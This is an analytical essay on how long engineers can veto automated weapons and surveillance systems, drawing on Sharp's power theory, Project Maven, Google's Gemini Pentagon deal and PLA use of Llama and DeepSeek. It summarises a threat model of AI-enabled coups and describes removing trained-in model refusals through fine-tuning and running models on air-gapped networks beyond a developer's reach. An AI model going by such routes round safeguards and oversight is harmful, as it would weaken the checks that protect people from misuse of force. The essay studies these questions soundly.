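# How long do automated weapons and policing systems need their engineers' consent?

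## The argument: engineers can refuse while a system is built, but perhaps not once it runs

Automated force means software and machines that do work soldiers, police officers and informers used to do, such as picking a face out of a crowd or steering a drone onto a vehicle. Engineers write the programs and train the AI models inside these systems, and some have refused to. How much a refusal achieves depends a lot on when it happens. A system's owner needs engineers during build time, when they design, train, test or update it, but may not need them during run time, when soldiers or police are using the finished system. Eleven cases bear on how much this difference matters, from government software in the 1960s to the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's AI model Claude in the Pentagon's classified networks.

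### Why rulers have needed so many people

In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Gene Sharp (1990) based a theory of strikes, boycotts and civil disobedience on an idea close to a truism, that a ruler's power comes from outside the ruler's own person. He listed six sources of that power: authority (people's belief that the ruler has a right to rule), the number of people who obey or help, their skills and knowledge, their habits and beliefs about obedience, material resources, and the punishments at the ruler's disposal. All six depend on people who could stop cooperating, even punishment, since somebody has to make the arrests. In an excerpt from his work that the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict (2016) published, Sharp counts the ruler's own paid "helpers" among these people, as well as the general population.

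Two details of Sharp's theory matter for automation. Sharp wrote that rulers depend on the "continual availability" of all this help, so a soldier who obeyed on Monday can still refuse on Tuesday. The theory also holds that rulers need more help as their control becomes more extensive and detailed, so a government that wants to know where every citizen slept last night would need an enormous number of watchers, any of whom could stop watching.

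Sharp thought that to be effective, refusal has to be widespread, persist despite punishment, and come from organized groups, because a united ruling minority can deal with isolated objectors one at a time. By that standard, refusal by a few dozen programmers looks hopeless.

Labour history suggests that engineers have better odds. Beverly Silver (2003), in *Forces of Labor*, a history of labour unrest since 1870, distinguishes two kinds of power that even a small number of workers can have. "Marketplace bargaining power" can come from scarce skills that employers want. "Workplace bargaining power" belongs to people who work at a key point in a tightly connected process, where a local stoppage spreads. In 2010 a strike at one car-parts factory in China shut down all of Honda's operations in the country, according to Films for Action's *Struggles at the Point of Production*. Just-in-time production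 had left no spare parts to keep the assembly lines going. Kim Moody (2023), in *In Search of Worker Strategy*, quotes John Womack Jr.'s general claim that the more technologies a producer joins together, the more links there are where workers can halt production.

Silver argues that workers also gained leverage over their own governments during the great-power rivalries and wars of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, because governments needed them in the factories and at the front. Governments tried to secure workers' loyalty by expanding their rights.

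The engineers behind an automated weapon seem to have both of Silver's advantages, scarce skills and a critical position. But the Honda strike worked because there was no stock of parts, whereas a finished program is a stock of the engineers' past work that the owner can draw on every day without using it up. Strikers can also be replaced. In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, a sympathetic critique, Brian Martin (1989) points out that when workers walk out of a factory, the company can typically recruit others without much difficulty. He adds that people's practical chances of withdrawing support depend partly on technology, which Sharp's theory treats as marginal.

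### What automation changes

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, starts from much the same observation as Sharp. Even a dictator relies on soldiers to apply force, civil servants to carry out policy and a workforce to keep the economy going. The report describes human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders as a crucial historical check on power, and warns that advanced AI could remove it. A head of state could replace soldiers with autonomous weapons and robots, and officials with AI systems, and have all of them answer to one person. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve very little, since the new rulers could replace the strikers with machines. They could also replace the people who had helped them into power.

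In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote the report, described a military coup in Ghana after which discontent spread so widely that the soldiers handed power back to a more democratic government. They could hold the buildings, but the country did not function well without everybody else's cooperation. Sufficiently powerful AI might replace those people. Davidson also thinks that controlling a tenth of an automated army could be enough for a coup, provided the rest did nothing during the crisis.

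Forethought says its argument assumes AI much more advanced than anything that existed in April 2025, with systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence. The argument is about where automation leads, and it offers no evidence that any army has reached that point. A weaker version of the argument assumes much less. If cameras and software do the watching that once took a thousand informers, then a thousand people have lost their chance to refuse, and the few who keep the software working are among the last people whose cooperation the owner still needs.

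### The argument in premises

Stated baldly, the pessimistic case about engineers goes like this.

1. Machines can do enough of the work of soldiers and police that their owner no longer needs most of those people's consent.
2. Building the machines needs engineers, who can refuse.
3. Running the machines does not need engineers.
4. So the engineers' veto expires at deployment.

The eleven cases test the third premise, but the others are also open to argument. How much force machines can take over is a matter of degree, and it differs between a border camera and an infantry company. Forethought expects that once AI can carry out AI research, companies could replace their human developers too, perhaps leaving only senior leaders with access to the most capable systems. It recommends that employees keep some influence over development even after their employer could do without them. If employers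 ignore that advice, engineers would be unable to stop a system by refusing to build it, so deployment would no longer be the point at which they lose that power.

The claim that running a system needs no engineers is appealing because a programmer consents once and the program then repeats the work for as long as the hardware lasts, whereas Sharp's soldier has to consent again every morning. The contrast is starker with AI models, because anyone who has suitable computers and a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, can run the model without asking the people who trained it. The owner can also keep the model on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or the supplier, so that no outside engineer can switch it off remotely.

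If the supplier keeps the model's weights on its own computers and the customer uses the model over a connection, the supplier can cut that connection. This is a much stronger power than declining to do further work. The concern that engineers can't refuse once a system is running therefore applies most clearly when the owner has everything needed to run it.

### Four kinds of work that may continue

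Even such an owner may need somebody to look after the system. "Maintenance" is too loose a word for this because it covers jobs with very different urgency, including one that is not engineering.

Repairing faults is the most familiar work that engineers do on a running system. Software goes into service with errors, some of which appear only under conditions that nobody tested. The computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's missile-defence project, described how the US military made such repairs. Programmers travelled by helicopter to Navy ships to change software in the field, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam still had debugging notes on their walls. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, a 2023 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, retells this to show how much human repair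 supposedly automatic equipment needed. Parnas thought the software became reliable only through such changes. But a program that has run for years under steady conditions may have few serious faults left that anyone will encounter.

A security hole is a flaw that lets an outsider read, alter or disable the system. Engineers close it with a patch, a small change to software already in use. An unpatched system works as well as before until somebody attacks it, and then the owner may lose the whole system within hours. The owner's need for patches therefore depends on who is trying to get in. Forethought lists hacking as one route to a coup, partly because military systems that share a design may share vulnerabilities, so one discovery could open many of them. An air gap keeps out attackers who come over the internet, but it also means that a person has to bring each patch to the system by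 hand.

A model may also need updating as the world changes. It makes more errors as conditions become less like the examples it learned from, which engineers call concept drift. The usual remedy is further training on new examples. In war the change is often deliberate. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* predicts that adversaries will corrupt the data that models depend on and move the fighting into situations the models weren't trained for.

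A surveillance system also needs people to enter data. It can only look for the people on its watchlist, and somebody has to add their names, photographs and addresses. Clerks and ordinary police officers can do this work, and it rarely falls to engineers. The owner therefore depends again on something like the many helpers in Sharp's account, but this gives programmers no leverage, because data entry could continue during an engineers' strike. A strike by clerks could leave the system without the data it needs, even if its code worked perfectly.

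### Unattended life and replacement time

Even if some of this work continues, the engineers' veto also depends on how soon the owner would be affected if it stopped, and how soon someone else could do it. This report uses two ad hoc terms for these times. Unattended life is how long a deployed system stays useful to its owner without further engineering work. Replacement time is how long the owner needs to find other engineers, another supplier or another system. Refusal can leave the owner without a useful system only if unattended life is shorter than replacement time.

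The measures roughly match Silver's two kinds of power. Scarce skills lengthen replacement time, and a critical position shortens unattended life. In 2010, the unattended life of Honda's assembly lines was a matter of days.

An invented example shows how the comparison works. Suppose that a recognition system starts with an accuracy of 95%, that it loses 2% of its current value each month without retraining, and that its owner considers it useless below 80%. After *t* months its accuracy is 0.95 × 0.98^*t*. Setting that equal to 0.80 and solving for *t* gives

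unattended life = ln(0.95 / 0.80) / −ln(0.98) ≈ 8.5 months,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Now the engineers walk out on the day after the last update. If the owner needs 6 months to replace them, the new team arrives to find accuracy at about 84%, with two and a half months in hand, and the refusal has cost the owner some quality and some money. If replacement takes 12 months, the system drops below the line in the ninth month and the owner goes three and a half months without a useful one.

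The answer depends heavily on numbers that outsiders seldom know. If the monthly loss is 1%, the system's unattended life doubles to about 17 months and refusal fails in both scenarios. If it is 4%, the unattended life is about 4 months and refusal works in both. The 80% threshold, which the owner sets, matters just as much. An owner who accepts 70% can run the original system unattended for about 15 months. A police force that cares little about stopping the wrong people can therefore keep using a bad system for a long time.

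The two periods need not start together, either. Unattended life runs from the last update, which may be months before anybody refuses. Replacement time runs from the day the owner starts looking for substitutes, and an owner who notices discontent among the engineers can start early. Buying from several suppliers shortens replacement time further. Forethought recommends that governments procure military AI from multiple independent providers so that no single company can plant hidden loyalties throughout the armed forces. This is sensible protection against a coup by a supplier, but it also helps the government quickly replace a supplier whose engineers refuse.

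Few real systems would decline so smoothly. Suppose that at the end of the third month, when accuracy is 89%, the people under observation change their appearance or routes and accuracy immediately falls to 60%. The system's unattended life is then only three months. Because replacing the engineers takes six months, the refusal that failed under the smooth decline now leaves the owner with a three-month gap. If the same change came in the seventh month, the new team would already be in place to deal with it.

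So neither the owner nor the engineers can tell from a trend line how long a system will run unattended. If each month carries a one-in-ten chance of a shock that large, the chance of at least one within six months is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%. A six-month refusal that looks pointless on the smooth curve would then have an effect nearly half the time. Security holes and rare faults behave like these shocks. A system can run for years with nothing visibly wrong, then fail in a way that someone has to fix that week.

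### The view that automation moves the work

Some scholars would reject the idea that these systems can run unattended. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that armies which adopt AI become "more reliant on people, not less". The argument draws on economics, where a new technology replaces some labour but also raises the value of whatever people must use alongside it. Cars, for example, replaced horses but created a need for roads, repair shops and petrol stations. In the article's account, AI is cheap automated prediction, and it needs good data and human judgment about what to predict and what to do with the answer. Both are hard to get in war because wars are rare, opponents try to be surprising, and people on the same side disagree about aims. Armies that rely on AI will therefore need people to keep adjusting it and negotiating over access to data for as long as they use it.

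Labour history offers some support for the idea that automated force could give workers leverage its owners don't expect. Silver, reading Marx, describes how each reorganization of production, from handicraft to factory to machine industry, destroyed old forms of workers' leverage and created new ones on a larger scale. Early observers of the assembly line were certain that it would destroy the labour movement, but it gave small groups of workers the means to stop whole plants.

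This is a good reason to doubt that running a system requires no engineers at all. It is weaker evidence that engineers keep a veto, because an army that relies on people does not necessarily rely on the people who object. The new work may go to contractors or to soldiers under orders, and Martin's point about recruitment applies to them as much as to factory workers. The article also assumes that people will do the repairs and adjustments. Forethought imagines AI doing much of that work too, in which case replacement time could shrink to almost nothing.

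*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that AI works best where institutions are stable, data are plentiful and the people in charge agree on what they want. Those conditions seldom hold in war between armies, but they often do in an authoritarian state's internal security work. The article calls the pairing of censorship and surveillance infrastructure with internal security operations a "sweet spot" for political uses of AI. If that is right, engineers' leverage also depends on whom a system targets. They would have the most leverage over weapons aimed at a foreign army that keeps adapting, and the least over systems that a government uses against its own population.

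## Project Maven: refusing a named military project, and why general-purpose AI is harder to refuse

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme, started in 2017, that uses AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage. Its targets were foreign and it needed skills that were scarce outside Silicon Valley, so Google's engineers ought to have had considerable leverage when they objected to it in 2018. They got Google to leave, but the Pentagon had lined up a replacement before Google had gone.

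### The protest and the handover

The military had 1,100 drones and more video than its analysts could interpret. According to The Intercept (2018), the military wanted machine-learning software to help analysts read the footage and aim strikes at the Islamic State. Google won a contract in September 2017 and tried to conceal it behind another contractor, ECS Federal.

Special operators in Somalia found Maven's first software useless and disconnected it, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project. A contractor later helped them get some use out of it, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

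Most Google staff outside the cloud division heard about the Maven contract only in February 2018, five months after the company signed it. By May nearly 4,000 employees had signed a petition, Gizmodo (2018) reported. It asked Google to cancel the contract and, according to Digital Trends, to promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". About a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told her staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. Executives had described Maven internally as a $9 million deal but had expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

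The petitioners made up roughly 5% of full-time staff, far short of the widespread refusal that Sharp thought necessary. They had warned that Maven would damage Google's ability to compete for talent, and a company that depends on scarce skills has reason to take that warning seriously.

Google kept working on Maven for the remaining nine months of its contract. Shortly before the contract ended, Kent Walker, a senior vice president, told staff that an unnamed technology company would take over and run some of the work on ordinary Google Cloud computers, The Intercept (2019) reported. Kraus writes that the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. That company was probably Xnor.ai, a start-up whose Maven work ended after Apple acquired it, according to GeekWire.

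By then the Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers. Anduril, a defence start-up, had won a Maven contract in 2018, according to Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019). Palantir, a data-analysis company, began work that year on the display platform that became the Maven Smart System. Microsoft started a $30 million drone-imagery contract in 2019 and Amazon a $20 million one in 2020, according to Data Center Dynamics.

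So the replacement time was at most nine months, counting from Greene's announcement to the end of the contract. It may have been much shorter, since the date the successor agreed to take the job is not public. This figure covers only finding a new maintainer for existing algorithms, and building equivalent ones from scratch might have taken longer.

The case provides little evidence of how long a system keeps working without its engineers, because Google worked until its contract ran out and helped with the transition. If the engineers had all walked out in April 2018, the Pentagon would have lost improvements to a product that many units didn't yet want.

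One member of the Maven team thinks the protest did real damage. In 2021, a US drone strike carried out without Maven killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul. He wrote that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. This is a guess by a supporter of the project, and nobody can check it. If he is right, the Pentagon replaced Google on the contract faster than it made up the lost progress.

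### The nine engineers who would not build an air gap

A smaller refusal earlier in 2018 got less attention but is more relevant to what happens after deployment. A group of influential engineers in Google's cloud division declined to build a security feature called an air gap, according to Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). Colleagues called them the "Group of Nine".

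Commercial cloud companies normally store many customers' data on shared machines. The air gap would have put one customer's data and computing on separate hardware, so an agency would know that its files were on a particular rack and nowhere else. Full isolation also shuts out the supplier, so the nine engineers were refusing to build something that would end Google's own access while the system was running. It is unclear whether they saw it that way. Bloomberg's sources, four current and former employees, said only that the engineers did not think Google should help the government wage war.

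Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard their objections and said the company would postpone the feature, according to one source. Another source said the group had reduced the feature's scope. Either way, the change hurt Google's chances of winning sensitive work, including parts of JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth at least $10 billion. Google dropped out of the JEDI competition later that year.

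By the measures used here, the nine had little leverage. Bloomberg judged that the feature was "not technically very difficult" and that Google could easily find other engineers to build it. The Pentagon did not need to wait for Google to do so, because Amazon and Microsoft already had the certificates to handle classified data. But the nine had influence over their colleagues, who treated them as heroes. The employees who spoke to Bloomberg called the nine's boycott a catalyst for the larger protest against Maven.

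Google eventually sold to customers with air-gapped networks. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. According to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, it agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks, which are also air-gapped. The nine may have delayed Google by years, but throughout that time the Pentagon could buy the same isolation from other companies.

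The promise Google made after the Maven protest also ended, after six years and eight months. Its AI principles of June 2018 ruled out weapons, along with surveillance that violated international norms. Google deleted both commitments in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who heads its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote a blog post that cited global competition for leadership in AI.

The old pledge might not have stopped the Gemini deal. It covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, which isn't Gemini's principal purpose. Even without the pledge, Google turned down an obvious weapon. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources. Eleven weeks later it had signed the Gemini deal, which allows any lawful use.

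### Who can see what the work is for

An engineer whose manager wants better vehicle detection in drone video knows roughly what the detections are for. In most AI work, engineers can't tell how their work will be used. Suppose a programmer writes a free software library for training neural networks. A traffic engineer uses it to train an image classifier that counts lorries. A military contractor obtains the classifier and fine-tunes it on drone footage. A systems integrator then connects the output to a map, which an officer uses to decide what to bomb.

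The programmer and the traffic engineer did most of the difficult work, but neither had a military project to refuse. The contractor and the integrator could see the purpose, but their jobs took less skill, so their employers could replace them sooner. If many military systems are built this way, the people with the most leverage will tend to know the least about how their work is used.

Something similar happened in Maven, where Google supplied the Pentagon with programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its library for building machine-learning models, and pointed out that they were open source, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly cancels an Xnor.ai Pentagon contract for military drone work*. The people who had written TensorFlow could not withdraw it from the military, which could download it like anyone else. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research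 and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that the gap between civilian and military uses is unusually small in modern AI, and that researchers are often unaware that their work may shape combat.

Sofia Liguori joined Google DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity through power grids more efficiently. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she resigned in October 2026 over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. In her resignation letter, she objected to racing to develop general-purpose AI at all, because she no longer believed it would do more good than harm.

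Engineers can still foresee military use to some extent. Anyone at Google who has read about the Gemini deal knows that the Pentagon may use the model for targeting or surveillance, but they can't know which of their improvements will matter there. An engineer who makes Gemini better at reading long documents helps both hospitals and intelligence analysts. Refusing to help the analysts would therefore mean refusing to improve Gemini for anyone, which is a lot to ask of someone who likes most of what the model does.

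### What engineers could refuse instead

Refusing a customer does not require foreseeing how it will use the technology. In April 2026, more than 580 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified work. They argued that harmful uses could occur on an air-gapped network "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Their logic seems right to me as far as it goes, but executives choose customers, and engineers can only press them to choose differently. Customers can also turn to other suppliers. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all accepted similar terms, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026). And a company that drops a customer can still serve it indirectly, as Google did when Maven's next contractor rented Google's computers.

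Integration work is easier for engineers to refuse by themselves, because whoever connects a general model to the drone feed or installs it on the classified server can see what the job is for. The Group of Nine refused such work. But a contractor such as Palantir can do much of this work, so the model's developers may never hear about it.

Contractual usage limits restrict how the customer can use the AI while engineers continue to work on it. Google's agreement states that its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon, and Google has no veto over lawful uses. Even a binding clause would be hard to enforce on a network that Google cannot monitor.

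Limits trained into the model would still apply on an air-gapped network, although a customer who holds the weights may be able to remove them by fine-tuning. Google has also agreed to help remove such limits. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organization LawAI, reads the agreement as requiring Google to step in if a technical safeguard prevents the government from doing something lawful. An engineer would then have to loosen the safeguard, which is a new task with a visible purpose. That engineer could refuse, but Google could then give the task to a colleague.

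### What staff action has changed since 2025

The April letter had about a thousand signatures by early May 2026, and Google signed the deal anyway. Earlier that year, some 800 Google employees and 100 at OpenAI had backed Anthropic's refusal to drop limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. More than 100 DeepMind employees had also demanded in an internal letter that nobody use their research or models for weapons development. Microsoft staff protested against the company's work for the Israeli military.

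OpenAI made some concessions over its own Pentagon deal. After it signed the deal, employees objected, at least one senior person resigned and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologized for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the employees, because customers were angry at the same time. To Bullock, OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against domestic surveillance that Google's lacks, though OpenAI had published only part of the contract.

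Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs have weakened tech workers since 2018. Google also closed many of the internal mailing lists that staff had used to organize. Protest has also become riskier. In 2024 Google fired 28 employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026).

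DeepMind's London staff have responded by trying to form a union. In May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted there backed recognition. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that the union's demands include an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. In November two unions asked a government arbitration committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report.

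When Steinhorn (2026) described the campaign in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on 1 December, the ballot had not yet been held. DeepMind maintained that a union could negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts staff work on. However, it was preparing to amend a lifelong ban on disparaging the company after Liguori published the clause. This is the most definite concession the DeepMind protests have won so far, and it concerns speech about the work without changing the military contracts.

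The organizers' most interesting idea is a "research strike", in which staff would stop improving Gemini. Strikers would not need to know which improvement helps which customer. Liguori told Steinhorn that such models "need continuous maintenance" and that their makers cannot withstand strikes. She is probably right about Google, which is constantly competing with other AI companies and would struggle to replace DeepMind's researchers. But a copy of Gemini on a classified Pentagon server would keep working during a strike, and if the Pentagon wanted something newer, it could turn to OpenAI or xAI. A research strike would therefore have to work as the Maven protest did, by making the contract do Google more harm than good.

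## Llama and DeepSeek in Chinese military and police work: open-weight models as a way around refusal

The Pentagon needed Google's agreement to use Gemini, but a state can use an open-weight model without the developer's agreement because anyone can download the weights. Researchers in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have built on an open model from Meta, although Meta forbade military use. The PLA has also sought tools based on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company with no known objection to military use.

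### ChatBIT

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT, a military intelligence chatbot they had built on Meta's Llama. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported on it for Reuters that November in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. Some of the researchers worked at two institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, and others at two civilian universities. They took a version of Llama with 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned it on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They designed ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and answer military questions, and hoped to extend it to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

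Accounts differ on which Llama model the ChatBIT researchers used. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 13B but give its release date as February 2023. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) traces it to Meta's paper from that month introducing the first Llama. The first Llama therefore seems more likely, and it was sixteen months old when the ChatBIT paper appeared.

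The paper gives little evidence that ChatBIT worked well. ChatBIT outscored Vicuna-13B, another Llama derivative of the same size, on tests that compare the wording of an answer with a reference answer. It also correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory, which Vicuna failed to do. But a model tuned on military dialogue should do better on such tests, and the results are weak evidence that a commander would find it useful. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what the researchers had achieved. Meta had an interest in playing the story down, but her doubt is reasonable. The paper does not report whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

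### Why the licence had little force

Meta's terms banned use of its models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of the models by the PLA was unauthorized and broke the company's policy.

To enforce such a ban, Meta would first have to discover that someone was breaking it. Outsiders know about ChatBIT because its makers published a paper, and a unit running Llama on an air-gapped network has no reason to publish one. Meta would then need a court that could make the user stop. An American court has no practical power over a military laboratory in Beijing, and a Chinese court is unlikely to order the PLA to obey an American company's licence. Cheung calls the restrictions "paper tigers". RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, likewise says the Llama 3 policy is challenging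 to enforce once the model has been released (RSIS 2025).

The ban probably has more force against a company with American customers and assets that a court could reach. But Meta can also change the licence. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* reports that Meta has since opened Llama to the US government for national security purposes, and calls this a major change in its policy. A Llama engineer who had relied on the original ban could end up helping both the US military, which has Meta's permission, and the Chinese military, which does not.

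Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove those refusals by training the model further. A US executive order of October 2023 named the removal of safeguards as a substantial security risk.

### From download to working system

The first step, downloading the weights, needs a technician and an internet connection. At two bytes per parameter, a 13-billion-parameter model takes 26 gigabytes. That fits on a memory stick, so one person can carry it onto an air-gapped network. The original developers have done the difficult work by then, and they can't recall the copy.

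The state then has to run the model on its own machines, which takes servers, AI chips and system administrators. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) reports that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked suppliers for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to use with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B, an open model from Alibaba. At two bytes per parameter, the two models' weights would take up about 204 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each have 1,280 gigabytes in total, so the laboratory would have had plenty of room for fine-tuning or for many users at once. Most of the documents McFaul and Bresnick reviewed concerned chips for the military's own premises, where no cloud company could cut off access.

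Fine-tuning a model takes machine-learning engineers, but not necessarily the ones who built it. Cheung reports that Chinese military researchers have used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers. For a square block of weights with 5,120 rows and columns, full retraining adjusts 26 million numbers, while low-rank adaptation at rank 8, a typical setting, trains 2 × 5,120 × 8 = 81,920, or about 0.3% as many. This reduces the computing power required enough for a small team to fine-tune the model.

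The team also needs people who know the subject. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025) describes a patent from a research institute of Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, for fine-tuning the open Chinese model ChatGLM on intelligence data. Military specialists would filter, check and add to the training examples, and update them periodically.

Finally, integrators connect the model to databases, cameras or drone feeds. This work is the least likely to end, because someone has to repair the connection whenever a database changes format or a unit buys a new sensor. In the Norinco design, the system would also consult a store of intelligence that would need updating in real time. Analysts and clerks can supply much of that material, as police officers do for Xinjiang's policing platform.

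None of these steps requires anyone from Meta or DeepSeek. The state avoids depending on the few people who can train a large model from scratch, but it still needs administrators, fine-tuners and integrators. Like the contractor and integrator in the drone-footage example, these people can see what the work is for but are easier to replace.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many required the contractor to finish within three to six months of signing. The PLA also has many firms to choose from. Of 338 entities that won AI-related PLA contracts, close to three-quarters were from outside the traditional defence industry and reported no state ownership, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025).

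If one integrator's staff walked out, the PLA could perhaps get a similar prototype elsewhere in three to six months, plus the time to run a new tender. This is only a rough guide, because the requests were mostly for small, experimental projects and a deadline in a tender doesn't prove that anyone met it. Replacing the integrators of a large system that many units rely on would probably take longer.

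### Requests, contracts and systems in use

DeepSeek largely replaced Llama in Chinese military documents in 2025. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. In a separate review of papers, patents and tenders, Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek and one that named Qwen.

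In the requests for proposals that McFaul and Bresnick describe, one unit wanted DeepSeek for translation, question answering, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Others wanted it to help command groups of unmanned vehicles, or to support propaganda and "psychological attack". These requests establish only what the units wanted. Probasco and colleagues say that their documents do not reveal whether any proposal led to a workable system that the PLA adopted. McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is deploying" Chinese companies' models, which requests for proposals can't establish. But they also warn that their evidence doesn't support comprehensive claims about adoption.

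Research papers and patents are even further from use. Engineers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose radar-jamming settings in a simulation, and Cheung reports that this raised the strategy's score by 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said a DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a claim Reuters could not verify.

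There are some signs of actual use. Cheung and Lau report that private companies have won PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools, which is better evidence than a tender. One defence contractor claims to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for analysing public information. Haver thinks it likely on this basis that the PLA is using DeepSeek for intelligence, but warns that sellers have reason to exaggerate. In February 2025 Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres per hour and that, according to Reuters, runs on DeepSeek. The unveiling does not show that soldiers have been issued the vehicle, and the Reuters report does not explain what a language model does aboard it.

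The police evidence is similar. Pomfret and Pang mention a 2024 paper on using Llama to process large amounts of data for policing, and Cheung describes research in the city of Yueqing on using such models to summarize and classify incident reports. Cheung and Lau say that police have begun to add DeepSeek to video surveillance to analyse faces, vehicles and crowds, but that most police applications are still pilots. They say local forces still rely heavily on manpower and mostly use DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks. Their source for this is a 2024 book, which is too early to be good evidence of how police used DeepSeek in 2025.

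A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. If that is true, the PLA had no refusal to get around, but the claim comes from a rival government, and DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. ChatBIT is the better example of an owner ignoring a developer's objection, though DeepSeek seems to have become much more important to the PLA. The two cases suggest that the PLA could keep using DeepSeek's existing models even if the company's engineers changed their minds, because it could keep copies.

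### What the copy cannot do

A downloaded model stays as it was when its developer published it. A 2024 article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper, argued that large models can draw only on their training data and cannot replace up-to-date intelligence, Haver reports. Integrators can get around much of this by giving the model recent documents with each question. Concept drift is harder to fix that way. For example, if people who fear surveillance invent new code words, the model may misread their messages until somebody fine-tunes it on fresh examples. But local engineers can do that, and the state can also download the next open model.

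Publishing a model's weights also gives opponents a copy. Cheung and Lau report that some Chinese analysts worry DeepSeek's openness could expose code and help adversaries manipulate the models. An attacker with the same weights can spend as long as needed searching for inputs that make the model produce wrong outputs.

A state without suitable chips can't do much with the weights. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told Reuters that using export-restricted chips for military purposes would be "a nonstarter, without support, software, or maintenance". If that were right, the chips' engineers would have the leverage that the model's developers lost.

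Reuters found some evidence against this. The United States banned exports of Nvidia's A100 chip to China in September 2022, yet in June 2025 the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering filed a patent for a target-detection system that it said had been trained on A100s. Reuters could not tell when the military had acquired the chips, and researchers can tolerate hardware breakdowns that operations staff could not. Still, military researchers were evidently using A100s almost three years after the ban. The PLA is also buying Chinese hardware. One large contractor, Shanxi 100 Trust, bases its machines mainly on Huawei processors and AI chips.

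### Whether a four-month lag matters

Open models also trail the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated the gap at about four months. On that estimate, a state that relies on open weights would get each new capability that much later than a customer of the leading closed supplier.

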